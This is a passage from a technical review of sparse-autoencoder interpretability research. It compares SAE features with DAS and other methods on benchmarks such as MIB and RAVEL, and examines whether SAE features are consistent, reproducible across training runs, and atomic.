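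MIB has no SAE result for GPT-2 small. The model answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions and at most 10% of the arithmetic problems correctly, so IOI is the only one of these tasks it can be used for. On IOI, MIB compares the errors of DAS, coordinates, principal components and whole attention-head outputs, where lower is better. For the subject's position, the first three are nearly tied at 2.20, 2.22 and 2.24, compared with 2.45 for whole outputs. For the subject's identity, DAS has a clearer lead, at 2.08 compared with 2.35 for coordinates.

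In its conclusion, MIB questions SAEs only as a way to represent "known causal variables". It also notes that it did not search exhaustively for the best settings for its baselines, and the history of the IOI result is a reason to take this caution seriously.

### Methods that beat DAS

MIB accepts new entries, and a shared task in 2025 invited researchers to improve on its baselines. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report two successful methods from the one team that entered the causal-variable track. Both modify DAS. After the swap mixes the base's and the source's rotated coordinates, the "nonlinear" method passes the result x through a small network during training:

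h = GELU(W_u x)

x̂ = tanh(W_d h)

The "orthogonal" method leaves out the network and applies only tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. In Llama, averaged over layers, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| Orthogonal | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| Nonlinear | 83 | 70 | 72 | No entry |

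SAE features scored 64, 50 and 55 on the three city attributes, so their average gap to the best supervised method grows from 9 points to 19.

The model's units could still be directions, as SAEs and DAS both assume. The nonlinear method uses its network only in training. If what remains at test time is an ordinary rotation, the improvement shows only that DAS had failed to find the best directions. The extra network also brought no gain over the simpler method on the cities. On addition, where MIB had suggested that a nonlinear representation might explain the poor results, the orthogonal method did no better than DAS, and nobody entered the fully nonlinear one.

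Success with a nonlinear method is also weaker evidence about the model. Arad and colleagues cite work showing that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, even one the model does not contain, because the method can learn to compute the variable itself. They call for further checks that the learned features belong to the model. The same worry applies less strongly to DAS, because its rotation can only combine existing coordinates linearly.

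### Do the same features recur across examples?

The tests so far start from a concept and look for units that carry it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) starts from whole tasks. If some units explain how a model does addition, they should recur from one sum to the next, and removing them should hurt addition more than it hurts unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani call these properties consistency and specificity.

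They tested circuits of SAE features only in Gemma-2-2B, on six tasks including addition, IOI and multiple-choice questions. For each example, they scored features by their estimated effect on the right answer and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the features that appeared in the circuits of at least half of 1,000 examples. Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when they delete its own circuit than when they delete another task's.

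| Gemma-2-2B, average over six tasks | SAE features | MLP neurons | Whole heads and MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 17.3% | 9.4% | 91 to 100%, depending on task |
| Specificity, as a share of normal accuracy | 28.3% | 29.7% | −0.2% |
| Average size of a task's circuit | 226 | 2,242 | A few dozen |

On these measures, SAE features are much like MLP neurons. Their higher consistency comes mostly from addition, where it is 41%, compared with 4% for neurons. Whole heads and blocks recur almost everywhere, but deleting the set found for one task hurts the other tasks as much as it hurts that one.

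The feature circuits are about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits, in large part because of how the study defined them. Features are mostly off, and only about 10,700 to 31,100 of them received a score on any one example, so the top 10% contained roughly 1,100 to 3,100. The top 10% of Gemma's 239,616 MLP neurons is about 24,000. The feature sets were therefore already 8 to 22 times smaller before the study checked which units recur across examples. Deleting the smaller circuits still did about as much damage as deleting the larger ones, so their size is useful to a researcher who has to read them.

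On the IOI task, deleting the 256 features that recurred across sentences left the model's accuracy at 100%. Deleting each sentence's top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from sentence to sentence. But the second deletion also removed many more features, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

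This kind of inconsistency is expected if features represent specific things, since a feature for "Mary" can recur in half of the sentences only if Mary does. A concept could still have a fixed set of units, because a researcher could put the features for all the names into one mask, as one could for all the countries in the city experiment. But a list of features from a few examples may omit most of those that matter for the next one.

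### Why some tests favour SAEs

SAEs have done well in some steering tests outside GPT-2 small. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that track patterns in the input from features that affect the output in an understandable way, and find that few features do both well. When they dropped features with little effect on the output, steering worked two to three times better and became competitive with supervised methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It treats SAE features as linear probes whose labels nobody knows in advance.

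However, poor feature selection cannot explain the results on cities, because the masks in MIB and in Chaudhary and Geiger's work already select features by their effect on the answer, so the tests must differ in some other way.

One possible explanation is the distinction that Peng and colleagues drew between known and unknown concepts. It fits MIB, where researchers specify every variable in advance and supervised methods perform best. It fits the other results less well, because the attributes in the IOI task and the concept in a typical steering test are also known, yet SAEs came close to supervised methods in both.

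Another possible explanation is the freedom to choose different features for each prompt. Makelov and colleagues also tried a stricter edit. They ranked the features once for each value of an attribute, by how well the features matched that value, and always edited from the top of the ranking. With task SAEs, this worked almost as well as choosing features for each prompt. Choosing per prompt may help, but it was not the main reason those edits worked.

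The content of the source prompt may be a more important difference. In the IOI test, the source differs from the base only in the attribute under study, whereas Tokyo differs from Paris in country, continent and many other attributes. Suppose that an SAE has a separate feature for each combination of subject and position, such as "John first", "John second", "Paul first" and "Paul second". To move John from second place to first, the IOI test supplies a source sentence with John in first place. Removing "John second" and adding "John first" makes this edit with two changes. If the source instead has Paul in first place and only the position should change, the correct result is still "John first". That feature is off in both sentences, so no swap can turn it on, and the dictionary that passed the IOI test fails this one.

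Real SAEs contain features of this kind. In the keys of the heads that copy the name, Makelov and colleagues found many features that combined a name with a position. They recorded how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, which would reveal the extreme case of one feature representing the whole sentence but could miss milder mixtures. Steering tests that check only whether the desired concept appears are even more lenient, because they don't require related facts to stay the same.

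The IOI successes also used SAEs trained on IOI sentences and worked on 64-entry vectors, while the city tests used general SAEs and worked on the residual stream. No experiment described here changes only one of these factors at a time. MIB's IOI task comes closest to the missing test, since its source sentences change the subject's name, its position or both, and it applies one fixed mask in GPT-2 small. Kissane and colleagues have already trained SAEs on that model's attention outputs, so someone could use those to add SAE results for this task.

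## Do the features belong to the model or to the training run?

On the IOI task, researchers overturned an early verdict against SAE features by training better SAEs on GPT-2 small, which changed the model's supposed units without changing the model. This is unsurprising if an SAE is only a tool, because better tools give better results. But a claim that certain features are the model's basic units is a claim about the model, so its truth should not depend on how someone trained the SAE.

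### What "atomic" requires

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. This means that there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and its members do not break down into smaller units. To meet this standard, an SAE's features should not split any further, should recur in training runs that start from different random values, and should not depend on the size of the dictionary.

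Features can fail these tests and still be useful. When Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier, they needed features that a person could recognise and delete, and it did not matter whether another SAE would have divided the same information differently. But if there are several equally good ways to divide up the hidden state, and a feature comes from just one of them, then a statement such as "this feature makes the model answer Japan" is partly about the SAE.

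Sparsity constraints give us reason to expect that SAE features are not atomic. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Suppose blue adds (1, 0) to the hidden state and square adds (0, 1). Two separate features need a total activation of 2 to represent a blue square, while a single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours the combined feature. A top-k limit does too, because the combined feature uses one of the k allowed activations instead of two.

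The nine-feature dictionary reconstructs everything, but none of its features stands for blue alone. Combining colours with shapes also takes more features. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate features or 100 combined ones, so larger dictionaries have more room for combined features.

### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Their method, called stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to the output of a smaller one and measures how the squared error changes. The error falls if the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rises if the smaller SAE already had that information. For example, if the hidden state has a value of 3.2 along some direction and the smaller SAE already supplies 3, adding another 3 raises the squared error from 0.04 to 7.84.

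Testing every combination of features would have taken too long, so they sorted the features by similarity. They called a feature novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE. When they added features one at a time from the 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature one, the novel features tended to reduce the error.

They then went from 768 to 12,288 features in steps. At each step, they first added the larger SAE's novel features, then replaced groups of similar features with their counterparts from the larger SAE. Both changes reduced the error on average. The replacements also reduced the number of active features, as expected if the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active features.

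The novel features show that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. Part of their reconstruction error comes from missing features, so better estimates of the activations of the features they already have would not remove it. Bloom's 24,576 features and OpenAI's 131,072 would therefore probably be different lists of units for the same model even if the two sets had been trained the same way.

Larger dictionaries also split features. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Splitting alone might mean that dictionaries of different sizes describe the same units at different levels of detail. But Leask and colleagues also found features in larger SAEs that closely resembled several features in a smaller one, which looks more like the "blue square" case.

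"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether SAE features can be broken down further by training a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE approximates each direction using a few more basic ones. In the paper's main example, a feature for Einstein split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts often resembled features from smaller SAEs.

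Deleting "Einstein" may change one concept or several, depending on the later layers, as with the overlapping directions for "French" and "capital city". If a later layer responds to the "Germany" direction separately, the deletion also weakens that concept. If the later layers respond only to the full combination, "Einstein" functions as a single unit in the model. Stitching and meta-SAEs compare reconstructions and directions, so they don't show which is the case.

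Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist. They advised researchers to try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task.

### A second training run

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with the same dictionary size on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values.

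Features have no natural order, so feature 500 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in the first SAE with a different feature in the second so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so such a match is very unlikely to be chance.

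Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the same MLP block in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. They trained nine SAEs in total on the Pythia block, and on average about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. The most frequently active features tended to recur in every run, and the rarest tended to appear in only one, though there were many exceptions.

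A feature that appears in only one run can still be interpretable. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well where the feature would fire. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. So if a researcher uses one SAE to list the concepts involved in some behaviour, the list depends partly on the random seed.

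Paulo and Belrose cite two earlier studies of GPT-2 small, one by Braun and colleagues, that found much higher overlap, with different runs sharing more than 90% of their features. The SAEs in those studies were smaller and used the standard design. When Paulo and Belrose trained their own SAEs on GPT-2, standard and gated SAEs also shared more features across runs than top-k SAEs did. In Pythia, larger dictionaries reduced the overlap and longer training increased it.

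Bloom's SAEs are therefore the more reproducible type and OpenAI's the less reproducible, yet OpenAI's did better in the city experiment. These results are consistent because the sparsity penalty can push two runs towards the same combined features, such as "blue square". We should expect runs to agree if they find the model's real units, but agreement does not show that an SAE has found those units.

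Another, less damaging interpretation of low overlap is that the runs divide the same information into different features. One run might learn "blue" and "square" separately while another learns combinations, and both dictionaries would carry the same information about colour. The hundreds of features that a mask swaps in the city experiment might then have the same joint effect in both runs, even if few of them match individually. The reproducible unit would be the space those features span, which is closer to the kind of subspace DAS learns than to one feature per concept.

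### How much of an SAE has to be learned?

If an SAE works because it has found the model's own directions, it should work much worse when its directions are mostly random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this prediction in Gemma-2-2B, after checking on artificial data whether SAEs recover known features.

In the more realistic case, where some features were much rarer than others, the top-k SAE had the highest feature recovery, at 43%. BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each feature) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one) recovered only 7 to 9%. All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance in the data, and they found mainly the most common features.

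The features' frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss the rest with little increase in reconstruction error, but it may then lack features a researcher needs, such as one for a single city, which would be rare.

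The exact percentages probably do not carry over to GPT-2 small. The artificial data had an average of 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five dimensions. An SAE with 32 active features in GPT-2 small has one for every 24 dimensions, so features should interfere with each other less if the true number of active features is similar.

For the test on Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs with about 74,000 features and compared them with three kinds of restricted SAE:

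- A frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value.
- A frozen encoder keeps every encoder direction at its random starting value, so that training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The table shows the variance explained by JumpReLU SAEs and the scores of BatchTopK SAEs on RAVEL, the benchmark behind the city experiment.

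| SAE | Variance explained | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |

The soft-frozen SAEs also came close to the trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on how well a single feature identifies a concept (0.69 versus 0.72).

The match between 0.73 and 0.72 is striking, but soft-frozen features can still learn more than their name may suggest. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along any one perpendicular direction. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with the direction of any given concept, so training can bring a soft-frozen feature much closer to a concept than it was at the start.

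The fully frozen decoder is the better test of random directions, and it scores clearly worse than the trained SAE. An edit can score 0.5 by changing nothing. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoder only 0.07 to 0.12 above it. Learned directions therefore help, as they did when Makelov and colleagues tried random ones on the IOI task. But an SAE can evidently get a good RAVEL score with directions quite far from the ones free training would choose, so a good score cannot show that an SAE's directions are the model's own. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the current metrics, not as a verdict against SAEs.

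Reconstruction quality probably explains much of the pattern. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the RAVEL scores of many Gemma-2-2B SAEs and how well each SAE preserved the model's predictions. An SAE has to retain a fact before anyone can edit it, and the soft-frozen SAEs reconstruct hidden states almost as well as the trained ones. This explanation also fits the poor results of Bloom's SAE on cities, but it does not account for most of the gap between OpenAI's SAE and DAS.

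### Causal effects that vary with the SAE

SAE features can still affect the model. Cho and colleagues compared deleting features tied to a single token with deleting other features of similar strength. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across seven pairings of a model with a set of SAEs, deleting the single-token features lowered the model's score for the token significantly more. They also found a significant effect in a separate test of GPT-2 small, using 220 features at one layer.

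The median effect was small in six of the seven pairings. The token's score dropped by between 0.002 and 0.027, and a drop of 0.027 lowers the token's probability by less than 3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median drop was 0.37. Cho and colleagues had also selected features whose decoder directions resemble the token's embedding, the model's initial vector for the token, and part of the effect may come from that resemblance. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the single-token features lowered the score by 1.9 on average, while the most similar other features lowered it by 1.3. Still, the single-token features lowered the score significantly more in eight of the nine layers where Cho and colleagues made this stricter comparison.

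In Gemma-2-2B, deleting a feature in an early layer mostly disrupted later layers, while deleting one in a late layer had a larger direct effect on the output.

A feature's effect also depends on which SAE it comes from, even within one model. Cho and colleagues matched features for the same token at the same layer in two sets of SAEs for Gemma models, Google's GemmaScope and a community set of BatchTopK SAEs. The BatchTopK features disrupted later layers more. In Gemma-2-2B, the two sets gave similar counts of disrupted later layers for 93% of the code and maths tokens, but for only 29% of function words. The largest differences could change the conclusion. For the token "al", as in "et al.", deleting the GemmaScope feature at layer 22 lowered the score by 0.38, while deleting the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72.

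When Cho and colleagues compared top-k and JumpReLU SAEs with the same dictionary size at the same layer, the JumpReLU features did more damage, so GemmaScope's use of JumpReLU does not seem to be the cause. The remaining candidates are other parts of the training recipe, such as the training data or the scaling of the decoder. For top-k SAEs, raising the number of active features, k, from 25 to 100 shrank the average drop in the token's score from 0.152 to 0.036, probably because more features shared the information about each token.

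The abstract makes the stronger claim that features from LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama models, are easily replaced by others, while GemmaScope features are much harder to replace "on the same base model". But the experiments used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, so the difference could also come from the models.

Some properties of features seem to depend on the model. Liu and Deng measured how many features promote a coherent group of output tokens at each depth. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, such features were common in both the first and last layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which uses separate matrices, they were almost absent in the early layers but made up more than half of the features in the last layer. Llama's early features activated on coherent groups of input tokens. We would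 expect this pattern if features reflect how each model handles tokens, although the SAEs differ as well as the models.

### The features that are active most

Zhang and Wang set out five conditions for features to serve as atomic units of explanation. Every concept should have a feature, no concept should have two, each feature should stand for one concept, no feature should be dead, and only a few should be active at once. They consider these conditions necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on whether later layers use the features in a given context. A dictionary could meet all five conditions even if the model did not use some of its features.

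Calling these conditions "necessary" may be too strong for some kinds of editing, since a mask can swap two copies of a feature together. But the conditions matter to anyone who wants to say what a single feature contributes.

Zhang and Wang tested features from more than 600 SAEs, paying particular attention to dominant features, which make up the largest share of the total activation on an average token. A language model wrote a short description of each sampled feature, then used it to rank three pieces of text by how strongly the feature would fire on them. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it, but dominant features are the ones a researcher tracing a circuit is most likely to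 encounter.

The results for GPT-2 small were mixed. In SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on the MLP output at layer 6, the most dominant quarter of features scored higher, 65.3% against about 62.6%. In an existing set of SAEs hosted by Joseph Bloom, it scored slightly lower, 66.5% against about 68%.

That existing set appears to be OpenAI's, judging by its name and two dictionary sizes. Zhang and Wang list these SAEs as standard rather than top-k, and the examples in their rankings have between about 190 and 1,490 active features per token. This suggests that they ran top-k SAEs without the step that keeps only the k largest activations. If so, we can learn little from the result about the SAE that Chaudhary and Geiger used.

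Dominant features also have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many such pairs per feature as the average for all active features. In their standard GPT-2 small SAEs with about 65,000 features, roughly 10% of the dominant features had a near-duplicate among the other dominant ones. Zhang and Wang trained these SAEs on only 74 million tokens, a quarter as many as Bloom used, so longer training might have removed some of the duplicates.

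A pair of features in Pythia-160M shows why duplicates complicate causal claims. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together, so a researcher reading the text would label them differently. But their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the hidden state in prompts where neither feature was active, both raised the score of the same test token, by 0.56 and 0.61. Deleting only one of these features would miss the cases where the other has the same effect, just as deleting one of the over-split position features on the IOI task would understate how much the model relies on position.
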